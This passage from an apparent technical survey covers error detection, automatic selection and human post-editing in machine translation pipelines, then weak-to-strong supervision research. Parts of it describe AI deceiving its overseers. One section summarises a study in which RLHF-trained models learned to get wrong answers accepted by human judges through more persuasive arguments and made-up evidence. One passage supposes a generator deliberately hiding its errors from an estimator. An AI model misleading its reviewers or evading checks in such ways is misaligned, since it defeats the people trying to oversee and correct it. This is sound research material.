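| AIP, second entry | 12 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| AutoLQA, GPT-4.1 version | 11 | 1 | 13 | 13 |

To find out which measures to trust, the researchers deliberately degraded the output of four language models and checked whether the scores fell. Deleting error marks at random raised the averaged scores, because many translations contain no errors and a system that marks nothing gets full credit for them. Stretching the marks to cover more of the surrounding text raised scores under a rule that counts any overlap of at least one character as a match. WMT's measure gives long errors more weight than short ones, although a single wrong digit can be a serious error.

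Their recommended measure pairs each predicted mark with at most one human mark, gives credit in proportion to the overlap, counts every mark equally regardless of length, and pools the results. Later work has only partly followed this advice. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) pools its results for the same reason, but it accepts any overlap as a match and checks its findings under other matching rules.

The gap between people and models was much smaller when the recommended measure was used on older test sets that three people had annotated. On English-German translations from 2022, people scored 43.6% and 41.3%, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 31.1%. On Chinese-English translations from 2023, people scored 39.8% and 42.1%, and Sonnet scored 40.0%. These older translations came from weaker generators, whose errors may have been easier to find. On the two 2025 language pairs, the best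 model scored only 22.4%, and there was no second set of human annotations to compare it with.

For correction, the balance of precision and recall matters more than the combined score. By the threshold rule above, the example corrector should rewrite a passage only if the passage has more than an 11.1% chance of being wrong. In WMT's 2025 results, GemSpanEval's marks had an average precision of 27.7%, so an editor confined to them would probably do some good, but their average recall was 10.9%, so the editor would miss most of the faulty text. AIP's marks covered more of the faulty text, 20.2%, but their precision was 9.8%, just below the threshold, even though the model was prompted to mark only what it was confident about.

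The comparison is rough, because a corrector's fix and break rates for a phrase differ from its rates for a whole output. It is also harsh on the estimators. The second human annotation in Japanese would fail the same test, with a precision of only 10.6% against the first, and editing a phrase that only one annotator disliked may still improve the translation. But with span marks of this quality, a corrector that must leave all unmarked text unchanged can't be expected to repair most errors.

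### Choosing between the original and the edit

A selector that compares the draft with the edit has an advantage over a gate because it has access to the corrector's changes. If it accepts a share *x* of the fixes and a share *y* of the breaks, the effective rates are *cx* and *by*. The condition for a gain has the same form as for a gate, so *x* ÷ *y* must exceed 2.375 in the example. A selector that is equally good at recognising fixes and breaks must therefore choose the better version about 70% of the time.

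The learned scores that Kanojia's team tested were right only about 57% of the time. At that rate, the effective fix rate would be 22.8% and the effective break rate about 2.2%. The break-even accuracy would rise from 88.9% to 91.4%, and at 95% accuracy the system would still lose 0.9 points. Real fixes and breaks may be easier to judge than the pairs in that test, many of which were probably close in quality. Combining a selector with a gate also helps, because each removes some breaks the other misses.

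SurreyPAI 1, the winning system in the 2025 correction task, used quality estimation differently. Lavie explains that it used the quality score supplied with each translation to choose one of six open models, some of them picked for their strength in the target language. That model then translated the passage again, with the quality information in its prompt. The system thus chose a model before the new translation existed, and Lavie describes no later comparison with the original translation. The system could replace a good translation with a worse one, and its high average shows only that the improvements outweighed such losses.

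Wu and colleagues retranslate first and select afterward. They ask a model to translate a passage, then repeatedly ask it in the same conversation for a better translation, and a selector compares the resulting candidates in pairs. In tests with GPT-4o mini on six languages, this gave better quality for the same budget than keeping the last revision, and better quality than choosing among independent translations. The result is consistent with how repeated correction works, since later drafts can be better or worse than earlier ones and a pool lets the system return to an earlier draft. But automatic metrics scored the translations, which is a weakness for any method that selects among candidates.

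### Selecting by the measure used for scoring

Selecting translations by an estimator's score makes the flaws it overrates more common in the output than in the candidate pool. Suppose one candidate in 100 has a flaw that makes the estimator score it above every sound candidate. A system that generates a single translation will deliver the flaw 1% of the time, but one that generates 50 and keeps the highest-scoring will deliver it nearly 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). If the team then measures quality with the same estimator, the flawed outputs will get the highest scores.

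WMT's organisers warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic ranking may favour systems that choose among candidates by estimated quality, and say the human ranking will replace it. Lavie tested the effect by removing the systems most likely to have been tuned towards metrics and checking how well each metric ranked the rest. Agreement with human rankings improved most visibly for the COMET family, the most likely target of such tuning, but barely changed for the strongest general-purpose language models used as metrics.

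Even a score that is independent of the system can be too coarse to confirm a small gain. Lavie estimates how far apart two translation systems' scores must be for there to be an 80% chance that human judges would also find a significant difference. For CometKiwi, the threshold is 0.048, more than twice the 2025 winner's average gain of 0.020. The estimate comes from comparing whole translation systems, not corrections of the same drafts, but it is another reason to want human scores before trusting a selector.

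### When the estimator shares the other models' weaknesses

An estimator is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to the generator's. If both models misread the same idiom, the generator will mistranslate it and the estimator won't flag it. The errors that remain in a fluent model's output are likely to be ones the estimator also misses, because learned estimators can overrate fluent text that departs from the source.

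In WMT's 2025 campaign, some systems wrote standard Arabic where the task called for Egyptian, or Serbian in the wrong script, and reached the human evaluation because the automatic filter had flagged nothing serious. Lavie then tested whether evaluators could identify translations that annotators had scored below 10 out of 100. In Serbian, a second human annotator achieved an F1 of 86%, and the best automatic evaluator 74%. In Arabic, the figures were 98% and 84%, but many evaluators scored exactly 76%, probably the result of flagging everything. In Icelandic and Russian, where the wrong language was not the main problem, the best automatic evaluators did slightly better than the human.

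Adding a second estimator helps only if it catches different errors. Suppose two gates each catch 60% of wrong outputs and flag 10% of right ones, and the pipeline corrects anything that either flags. If their decisions are independent, together they catch 84% of wrong outputs and flag 19% of right ones, and the gain in the running example rises slightly, from 0.73 to 0.78 points. If they miss the same errors but raise different false alarms, they still catch only 60% of wrong outputs but flag 19% of right ones, and the gain falls to 0.3 points. Two language models with similar training may well be close to the second case. A language identifier or a check that no numbers have changed measures translation quality much less well, but is more likely to catch what a language model misses. WMT suggests such simple checks for its error-free task.

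Estimators can also share a stylistic bias. FACET ranked human translations made by post-editing machine output first or second in every language pair that had them. It ranked human translations made from scratch much lower. In the two pairs that had both kinds, the post-edited translations came first and those made from scratch came fifteenth. Kim and colleagues suggest that post-edited text may be more polished, or that the judge may score translations more leniently when they stay close to the structure of the source. If the second explanation is right, a gate like this would send free, natural translations to the corrector, which would make them more literal.

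All of this assumes that errors are accidental. If a generator did poor work deliberately, it could put its errors where the estimator was least likely to detect them, and a catch rate measured on ordinary errors would overstate how many of these the estimator catches.

Errors that the gate misses never reach the corrector, and a developer who inspects only the flagged outputs will not see them. Finding them requires labelling a random sample of the outputs that passed. With the first gate in the running example, 20 of every 875 passed outputs are wrong, so finding 30 missed errors takes about 1,300 labels. People have to supply most of those labels, and the missed errors are the ones that look most like correct outputs.

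## Why human editors miss errors in fluent output

People usually make the last check in a correction pipeline, and they supply the labels that developers use to test the earlier steps. They are not fully reliable in either job. Human editors leave many errors in fluent text, including some they could easily have fixed, and they change text that was fine.

### Deference and lack of knowledge

Editors may miss an error because they don't know the right answer. For example, a translator who has never seen a legal term can't tell that the draft mistranslates it. Editors may also show *deference*, accepting a draft they know enough to correct because it looks competent or comes from a trusted system. In a related effect, *anchoring*, the draft shapes how the editor reads the source, so a different reading never comes to mind. Language models show a version of anchoring when their edits stay close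 to the draft.

An experiment can distinguish deference to the draft from lack of knowledge. Suppose 100 translators translate a sentence without help, and 80 get its meaning right. Another 100 from the same pool edit a fluent draft that has the meaning wrong, and 50 correct it. If lack of knowledge were the only problem, about 80 editors would have corrected the error. About 30 of the 50 who missed it probably could have translated the sentence correctly themselves, but the draft misled them.

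Further variations of the test can show how the draft led editors to miss the error. If editors fix it once someone points to it, they had the knowledge but hadn't looked closely enough. If they fix it more often when the same draft is labelled as a weaker system's work, trust in the system was part of the reason they missed it. A glossary or a better-qualified editor helps with missing knowledge, but a well-qualified editor can still defer to the draft.

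### Students editing a better draft

*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) repeated a 2014 experiment with a better translation system. In the original, 43 Japanese students of English edited Google's statistical translation of a 486-word Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. In the new experiment, 28 similar students edited Google's neural translation of the same passage. Both groups had taken only a short practical course in translation.

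| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors corrected, on average | 24.1 (77.7%) | 6.8 (68%) |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Perceived effort (translating from scratch = 100) | 75.1 | 79.1 |
| Amount of text changed (0 to 1) | 0.247 | 0.210 |

The neural draft had a third as many major errors and led to a better final text, with fewer than half as many. But the students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the neural draft, and the work felt no easier.

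The drop in the correction rate is weak evidence on its own. Yamada describes it in the conclusion as not significant, and with only ten major errors in one short text, a single hard sentence can change the rate substantially. One sentence accounted for 38% of all the errors the students left.

In one sentence, Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer", but the draft had him moving to NeXT. Students changed this sentence less than average, so most of them probably never noticed the error. In another, Jobs "was credited" as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, but the draft had him becoming a member. Students changed that sentence more than average, but some who noticed the problem didn't know the right correction and wrote, also wrongly, that he had invested money.

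The Amelio error looks like deference to the draft, but Yamada attributes it to limited English. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the students translated two other passages from scratch but not this one, and nobody knows how many would have understood "turned to" without the draft. The same two sentences had also caused the most trouble in 2014.

Yamada has a more general explanation for the lower correction rate, which is that the neural system's errors resembled the students' own. The statistical draft contained untranslated words and broken syntax, which students rarely produced themselves and could easily spot. The neural draft's most common error was mistranslation, which was also the students' most common error when they translated from scratch. Yamada also cites an estimate that neural systems of the time would score at least 900 on a standard English test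 on which these students averaged about 800, so the students were probably weaker in English than the system.

### Professionals and drafts of different quality

In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues tested whether professional post-editors produce better final translations when they start from better drafts. Fifteen post-editors produced Czech versions of 99 English passages from news, legal, audit and technical documents. The drafts came from 13 neural systems, ten of them snapshots of one system at different stages of training. The researchers also included a human translation and some untranslated text. Seventeen other professionals then revised the results and marked the remaining errors by severity.

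Editors made fewer changes to the output of better systems. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the edited text scored 0.65 against the worst system's drafts, up to 0.80 against those of the best systems, and 0.90 against the human translation.

Editing time followed no such pattern. Translating from scratch took 6.0 seconds per word, and correcting the human translation took 3.2. Correcting machine drafts took between 4.1 and 8.3 seconds per word, and for six of the 13 systems it was slower than translating from scratch. Editors spent 5.1 seconds per word on the weakest system's drafts and 8.0 on drafts from one of the strongest. Each system's average comes from eight documents handled by different people, so differences between editors may hide a modest real effect.

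The researchers also found no significant relationship between a system's quality and the severity of the errors left after editing. Editors apparently did more work on weak drafts and reached a similar result. If editors accept more of the remaining errors as drafts improve, that deference could explain why better drafts did not produce better final texts. But the differences between systems may also have been too small to show up in the reviewers' error marks.

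Editing clearly helped. Reviewers gave one strong system's raw output an average error severity of 0.83 per sentence, and 0.28 once a professional had edited it. They gave the unedited human translation 0.59, yet they changed it more than the raw machine output, with similarity scores of 0.87 and 0.92. The amount an editor changes is therefore a poor guide to how serious the errors were.

### Edits that express a preference

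An editor may also change a correct translation to suit their own taste. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, Fischer and Läubli (2020) studied this with ten in-house translators at an insurance company. Each received a document in which half the segments came from a machine translation system built for the company's texts and half from a professional translator. The researchers told them all of it was machine output and asked them to correct spelling and grammar but not style.

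| German into | Human segments edited | Machine segments edited |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20 of 150 (13%) | 37 of 150 (25%) |
| French | 67 of 237 (28%) | 90 of 238 (38%) |
| Italian | 65 of 244 (27%) | 50 of 248 (20%) |

Across the three languages, the translators edited 24% of the human segments and 28% of the machine ones. The difference was significant in English and French, but in Italian they edited the human translation slightly more often.

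Some of these edits fixed real errors. The translators edited 152 human-translated segments but flagged at most 88 for wrong terms, omissions or typographical problems, so at least 64 of the edited segments had none of these problems. Some of them may have had grammatical errors or mistranslations, but a professional translator probably didn't make that many, so a good share of the edits must have been matters of preference.

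Participants' beliefs about who or what produced the text may have increased the number of errors they marked. One participant complained that the machine had "overcorrected" a segment that a person had written. People may find errors in human text because they expect them from a machine. They may also overlook a system's errors because they trust it. Fischer and Läubli suggest testing whether translators treat the same text differently depending on where they think it came from.

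The result means that developers can't treat the number of edits as the number of errors. If reviewers change 28% of a model's outputs, that doesn't show that 28% were wrong, because the reviewers might also have changed 24% of a competent person's outputs.

### Over-editing and under-editing in one text

Like a language model, a human editor can make unnecessary changes to a text and still miss errors in it. Editors tend to change a phrase because it is awkward, even if it is correct, and to overlook a wrong meaning when the sentence reads smoothly.

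Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, counted both kinds of mistake. They compared 16 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) with four people from translation and linguistics, whom they call translators. Both groups edited French translations of English NLP abstracts, produced by three commercial machine translation systems. The researchers were encouraged to edit abstracts of their own papers. The table covers the 24 texts that both groups edited, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

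| Result of the edit | NLP researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 255 (72% of errors) | 194 (54%) |
| Error changed but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Error left untouched | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| Correct text replaced with a good alternative | 99 | 49 |
| Correct text made worse | 33 | 26 |

Almost a third of the researchers' changes, and a quarter of the translators', were to text that was already correct. Both groups still left many errors uncorrected.

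The researchers probably did better because they knew the field's French terms and had often written the abstract themselves, so they knew what it was supposed to say. The translators left nearly twice as many errors untouched, but deference may explain little of that difference if they didn't know that a term was wrong. Minder's group suggests that translators may also leave errors because they follow post-editing guidelines and make only the changes they consider necessary. There were only four translators, so individual habits could matter as well.

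Editing still improved the texts greatly. On an error-based scale with a maximum of 100, the drafts averaged 61.7, the translators' versions 77.9 and the researchers' versions 87.2. However, the COMET score rose by less than one point for either group across the wider collection, so a team relying on COMET could have concluded that it hardly needed the editors.

### Highlighting possible errors

If editors miss errors through inattention, highlighting suspicious words should help. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested this with 24 professional translators, 12 working from English into Italian and 12 into Dutch. They edited biomedical abstracts and social media posts translated by NLLB, an open neural system. In each language, three translators worked without highlights and three worked with each of three kinds:

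- Human-made highlights marked words that at least two of three other translators had changed.
- xCOMET highlights came from a model trained to find translation errors.
- Uncertainty highlights marked words on which the translation system itself was unsure.

The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as a missing negation or swapped numbers. Other translators marked the ordinary errors that remained in a sample of 148 segments.

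| | No highlights | Human-made | xCOMET | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors highlighted | None | 65% | 62% | 100% |
| Planted errors corrected | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Major errors left in Italian (55 in the draft) | 19 | 6 | 28 | 42 |
| Major errors left in Dutch (39 in the draft) | 24 | 32 | 30 | 18 |

Without highlights, professionals missed more than half of the planted errors, including some that took no special knowledge to find. For example, only one of the six editors without highlights corrected a pair of swapped numbers, which they could have found by comparing the draft with the source. The other five either didn't check the numbers or didn't notice the difference.

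Highlights raised the correction rate by 16 to 19 percentage points, but each condition had only six editors, with 78 chances between them to correct an error, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. The uncertainty highlights covered every planted error, but editors left 40% of them uncorrected. One error changed "No significant differences were found" into a claim that there were differences. The uncertainty highlights marked it in both languages, and two of six editors corrected it, compared with three of six who had no highlights.

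Automatic highlights did not consistently reduce the ordinary errors that editors left in the text. In Italian, editors with either kind of automatic highlight left more major errors than editors without highlights. In Dutch, the group with uncertainty highlights left fewer, while the group with xCOMET highlights left more. Each group had three editors, so differences between individuals could easily produce this pattern.

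Editors may have learned to ignore the highlights because so many were wrong. They changed only 25% of the text marked by the uncertainty highlights in Italian and 20% in Dutch. Some complained that the highlights were "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". An editor who has reasonably dismissed several false warnings may then overlook a highlighted error.

Highlights can also prompt edits that editors would not otherwise make. Sarti's team measured this by comparing how often editors with and without highlights changed the same words. In Italian, editors who saw the human-made highlights changed 37% of the highlighted text, while editors who didn't see them changed 18% of it. In Dutch, the figures were 26% and 28%, so the highlights had almost no such effect. The researchers suggest a cultural difference, though again each group had only three people.

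Most editors thought the highlights had not helped them find errors they would have missed, but results on the planted errors suggest the highlights did help. Editors' opinions of a tool are therefore a poor substitute for counting errors. *TranslationCorrect* (Wasti, Hung and colleagues, 2025) combined error predictions with an editing interface and found that users worked more efficiently and were more satisfied, but neither result shows that they left fewer errors in the text.

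These studies used dedicated translation systems. Editors may miss a larger share of the errors in a current language model's output if the remaining errors are harder to notice, but the experiments did not measure this.

### When the AI is better than the person

Experiments outside translation also suggest that a weaker person often makes a poor final judge. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI is the better one, its performance alone is the do-nothing baseline.

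Combinations of people and AI gained when the people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. The average hides this difference, which matters for pipeline design. In *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, Clark (2024) gives the example of fake reviews, which AI alone detected with 73% accuracy. Giving people the final decision lowered the accuracy. People who can't reliably tell a fake review from a real one will also have trouble telling when the AI is wrong.

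Results also depended on the type of task. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that human-AI combinations often fell short in decision-making but showed more promise in creative work. Post-editing involves both, since the editor decides whether a sentence needs a change and then writes the new version. A reviewer who only approves or rejects outputs is just making decisions, where combinations often fell short. The studies date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about how people work with today's models, which outperform people at many more tasks.

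The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a later analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because doctors and models made different errors. The method pooled their diagnoses instead of having a doctor edit the AI's answer, so a plausible AI answer could not anchor the doctor's.

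### Outputs trained to win approval

Fluency can incidentally make errors harder to notice, but training on human approval might have this effect systematically. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that score well on a prediction of human judgement. If people approve wrong answers that sound right, the model can improve its score by making wrong answers more convincing.

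In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They hired 35 people to judge the story answers and ten students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. The table shows how often the judges accepted a wrong answer as right.

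| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific human judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. The judges didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes for story answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one. After training, the story model's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more believable. The programming model's code was harder to read but often passed every test the judges devised.

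Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that most questions were impossible to answer. The model that scored the answers was not given the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check whether it was true.

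A post on ICLR Blogposts describes a new run of one of the story experiments with complete stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When the researchers restored the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original problem did not return, so it must have depended on other details as well. Wen's group told them the limited information was deliberate, since human evaluators often have limited information too.

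The critics did not repeat the human study, and their findings don't overturn its result that judges accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. The experiment therefore remains good evidence that people under time pressure accept polished wrong answers, but weak evidence that a well-designed training process produces such answers. A developer who trains a generator on its reviewers' approval should still check after each round how often those reviewers accept its wrong answers.

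### Tests for human reviewers

A developer can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting known errors in their normal work. Where possible, these should be errors the generator itself has made. Some should take no expertise to spot, such as a changed number or a missing "not". If reviewers miss many of those, lack of knowledge is not the main reason they miss errors. Planted errors should be rare, or reviewers will start looking for them and do better than usual. The developer has to remove any that reviewers miss before the text reaches a user.

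For each planted error, it is worth recording whether the reviewer left it alone, replaced it with another error, or corrected it. The developer can then show reviewers where the missed errors were and ask them to try again. Reviewers who now correct them already had the knowledge to do so. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 50% to 69%, and it is wider if there were only a few reviewers. Yamada's students ranged from 40% to 90%, so testing two or three reviewers reveals little about a larger team.

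Outputs already known to be acceptable can reveal unnecessary editing, which planted errors can't. This works for people as it does for models, provided the developer mixes the outputs into the normal work and hides where each came from. A second expert can judge how many of the changes did harm. It is better to mix whole documents than single sentences, because mixing sentences can create inconsistencies. In Fischer and Läubli's experiment, a translator flagged that the mixed human and machine translations used different French terms for the same type of business.

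The same material can be used to test whether reviewers' trust in a model affects how many errors they correct. Half the reviewers see an output labelled as coming from a strong model, and half see the same output labelled as coming from a weak one. If reviewers correct a smaller share of the errors under the "strong" label, hiding the source in normal work may help them correct more.

To measure the draft's effect, the developer should have some reviewers answer before they see it and the others edit it as usual, then compare how often each group is right on items where the draft is wrong. For a long output, reviewers might answer only the most important question, such as whether a drug is safe for a patient.

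A reviewer's independent answers can also help select outputs for further checking. Suppose the generator is right on 950 of 1,000 questions, and a reviewer working alone is right 75% of the time, whether or not the generator is. The reviewer will disagree with about 238 of the right answers and at least 37 of the 50 wrong ones. The generator is right in more than 80% of these disagreements, so a disagreement should be treated only as a reason to check the output against the source or pass it to someone better qualified.

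Working without a draft also has drawbacks. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, translations made from scratch had an average error severity of 0.61, compared with 0.51 across all the texts. The draft probably helped editors more often than it misled them. A developer may therefore want to ask reviewers for independent answers only on a sample of outputs, or on those where a missed error would be most serious, and show them the draft after they have committed to an answer.

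## What happens when corrected outputs become training data

A bad edit in a deployed system affects the people who read the edited answer, but in training data it becomes an example of what the next model should write. If a corrector tends to delete caveats, it may do so in hundreds of examples, and a model trained on them may leave out caveats in answers the corrector never edited.

The harm from mistakes in the training data depends heavily on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 answers, 500 on each of 20 topics, and each topic has one rule for the model to learn. After correction, 1,000 answers are wrong. If the mistakes are random, each topic has about 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and a model that learns the most common pattern gets all 20 topics right. If the corrector has instead misunderstood two topics, all 1,000 answers on those topics are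 wrong, and the model learns the wrong rule for both. The data are 90% accurate in both cases, but the first model could approach 100% accuracy while the second would stay near 90%.

Collecting more data helps only with random mistakes. If each answer on a topic has a 40% chance of being wrong, the wrong answers outnumber the right ones about 25% of the time in a set of 11, and about 2% of the time in a set of 101. A corrector that always makes the same mistake will make it in all 101. Random mistakes still do some harm, because language models don't simply learn the most common answer. A model that reproduced the mix of answers in the first training set would be wrong 10% of the time.

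### The traces that drafts leave in edited translations

Post-editing can create a pattern even when the editor fixes every error, because the editor keeps much of the machine's wording. Researchers call the measurable differences between post-edited translations and translations written from scratch *post-editese*. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for them in three collections of translated news and subtitles, using four measures:

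- Vocabulary variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.
- Lexical density is the share of words that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs.
- Length difference is the gap in length between the source and the translation, divided by the length of the source.
- The grammar score compares the order of word types (noun, verb and so on) with typical text in each language. It is the text's perplexity, or unexpectedness, under a model of the source language minus its perplexity under a model of the target language. A low score means that the translation follows the source language's patterns.

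The table shows how far edited and raw machine translations fell below human translations on two of these measures.

| Translation | Variety, edited | Variety, raw | Grammar score, edited | Grammar score, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-English news | −2.1% | −2.9% | −13.8% | −33.7% |
| English-German news | −1.8% | −3.6% | −11.3% | −32.3% |
| Spanish-German news | −1.3% | −5.9% | −8.6% | −20.7% |
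| English-German subtitles | −3.9% | −10.9% | −6.3% | −18.7% |
| English-French subtitles | −1.2% | −6.0% | −2.0% | −11.1% |
| Chinese-English news | −4.8% | −7.0% | −3.3% | −3.1% |

In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the edited text falls between the raw machine translation and the human one. The exception is the Chinese-English grammar score, where the editors had corrected output from a worse system than the one that produced the raw translations. In the other five rows, editors recovered between 30% and 81% of the lost variety. Edited text also had a lower lexical density than human translation in all six cases, and in five of them it was closer in length to the source.

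A better generator can leave a stronger trace in the edited text. In the subtitles, neural translations needed less editing than statistical ones, but their vocabulary was less varied after editing. In German, vocabulary variety was 4.2% lower than in the human translations for edited neural output and 3.5% lower for edited statistical output. In French, the gaps were 1.9% and 0.7%. On the grammar score, however, the neural systems left the weaker trace.

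Toral acknowledges that the comparison between post-edited and human translations is uneven. The European news texts were originally written in Czech, and the human translators worked from the Czech while the machines worked from a translation of it. For the subtitles, professionals did the post-editing, but volunteers may have written the human translations. Only the Chinese-English comparison avoids both problems.

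Later work questions how general the pattern is. *What Influences the Features of Post-Editese?* (Castilho, Resende and Mitkov, 2019) describes mixed evidence and examines the effects of editing level, translator proficiency and subject matter. *Studying Post-Editese in a Professional Context* (Volkart and Bouillon) found poorer vocabulary, lower density and less varied solutions in real English-French translation jobs. But *Are post-editese features really universal?* (Volkart and Bouillon, 2023) compared two language pairs and three translation systems and found that four candidate features depended strongly on both the pair and the system. A developer therefore can't assume that a trace measured in one generator's edited output will appear in another's.

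Post-editese can be harmless in a single text. Toral cites several studies that counted errors and found post-edited translations as good as human ones or better, and consistent vocabulary is often desirable in technical writing. But the loss of variety could accumulate over several generations of models. As a hypothetical example, if each new system lost 6% of the variety in its training text and editors restored two-thirds of the loss, the text available for training the next system would be 2% less varied. After five generations the loss would be nearly 10%, even if no single edit looked wrong. Toral raises the same long-term worry about the target language itself.

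### References that favour the edited system

The same traces can distort evaluation when the references are post-edited or automatically selected machine translations, as WMT planned for its 2026 evaluation tasks.

Suppose systems A and B translate equally well, and the reference is an edited version of A's translation. A's output shares most of its wording with the reference, while B's good alternatives count as differences. In WMT's 2018 neural German task, the raw translations were about 25 edits per 100 words closer to their own post-edits than to independent human translations. If B's output differed from A's post-edits as much as an independent translation would, A would have a similar advantage over B. The real advantage would probably be smaller, because two machine translations usually resemble each other more than either resembles an independent human translation. Systems trained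 on A's output would share some of this advantage.

Automatic selection creates a similar bias towards whichever system supplies the chosen translation, and towards anything the selector overrates. Learned metrics such as COMET are probably less affected than edit rate because they give credit for different wordings of the same meaning. WMT ranks its evaluators by their agreement with human judgements, and references are an optional input, so the bias mainly affects evaluators that use references.

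A developer who trains on post-edited text and tests against references made the same way may not notice the problem, because the model's output and the references will share the same patterns. The test set needs some references translated from scratch, or human ratings that don't depend on a reference. Recording which system drafted each reference also helps, because the developer can then check whether that system's scoring advantage disappears on references made without it.

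### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In alignment research, the idea of training a strong model on a weaker one's answers comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. At OpenAI, they used weak models as a stand-in for people who will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

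share recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If a weak model scores 60% and a strong model trained on correct labels scores 90%, the gap is 30 points. A strong model that scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels has recovered half of it. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned language tasks from a model at the level of GPT-2. The strong models almost always did better than their supervisors, a result called *weak-to-strong generalization*. But when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

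The strong model can outperform its labels because it already has much of the ability it needs, and the labels mainly specify the task. It also copies some of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that strong models' rate of agreement with their supervisors often exceeded the supervisors' accuracy, which is possible only if the strong models copied some errors. Adding a training term that rewarded the strong model for confidence in its own predictions reduced this copying and raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks to nearly 80%.

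The same researchers used science questions to test whether the pattern of errors matters when labels are equally accurate. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the supervisor was instead a simple classifier that used only some of the features available to the student, the student could learn to reproduce its mistakes exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor.

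In a more extreme test, the researchers added the weak model's verdict to every question, so that the student could match the weak model's labels by repeating the verdict. The student recovered almost none of the gap, compared with about a fifth when the verdict was left out. These experiments support the contrast between random and systematic mistakes, although real correctors' mistakes will usually be a mix of both. A strong model may also be better at predicting a person's habits than these students were at predicting a small model's.

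### Replacing examples when a judge prefers the correction

A developer can also improve the training examples before the final model learns from them. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, had a small model write the original answers and then let a larger model propose replacements. The small model, given separate training as a judge, chose between them. In the terms used here, the weak model is a selector and the strong one an editor that can rewrite the whole answer. Each round has five steps:

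1. Split the training examples into two halves.
2. Train one copy of the strong model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it did not train on. On its own half, it would be more likely to repeat mistakes it had memorised.
4. Ask the weak judge to compare each new answer with the existing one. In the maths and coding tasks, the judge compares only pairs that give different results.
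5. Replace the existing answers that lose, up to 15% of the training set, starting with those where the judge is most confident. Then train a fresh copy of the strong model on the whole set.

The alternative was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a judge's choices to train the model itself, making the chosen answers more likely. In one experiment on the GSM8K school maths problems, a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one. The table shows the larger model's accuracy, with a DPO variant designed to tolerate wrong preferences in the last row.

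| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing training examples | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO adjusted for noise | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |

Replacing examples raised the score by only two points between the first and third rounds, but DPO lowered it in every round. Ye and colleagues think DPO pushed the model too far towards the judge's mistaken preferences. Retraining from scratch avoids some of this. A wrong choice still adds a bad example, but the next model doesn't directly inherit the previous one's errors. The noise-tolerant variant may have helped so little because it assumes mistakes are random, while the small judge's mistakes were systematic.

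The weak judge was essential. When the researchers replaced 15% of the examples in each round without using it, performance fell on all three tasks tested (maths, database queries and safe instruction-following). This is surprising because the strong model's answers to new questions were more accurate on average than the answers it was trained on. One possible explanation is model collapse, in which models trained on unfiltered model output get progressively worse.

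Ye and colleagues reason that the data will improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. That is true if the replacements are at least as accurate as the originals, but the judge has to do better when the originals are more accurate. If the original alone is right three times as often as the replacement alone, the judge must be right more than 75% of the time to improve the data. In the experiment, a small model wrote the originals, so improvement was relatively easy. It would be much harder if a weak editor were changing a strong generator's answers.

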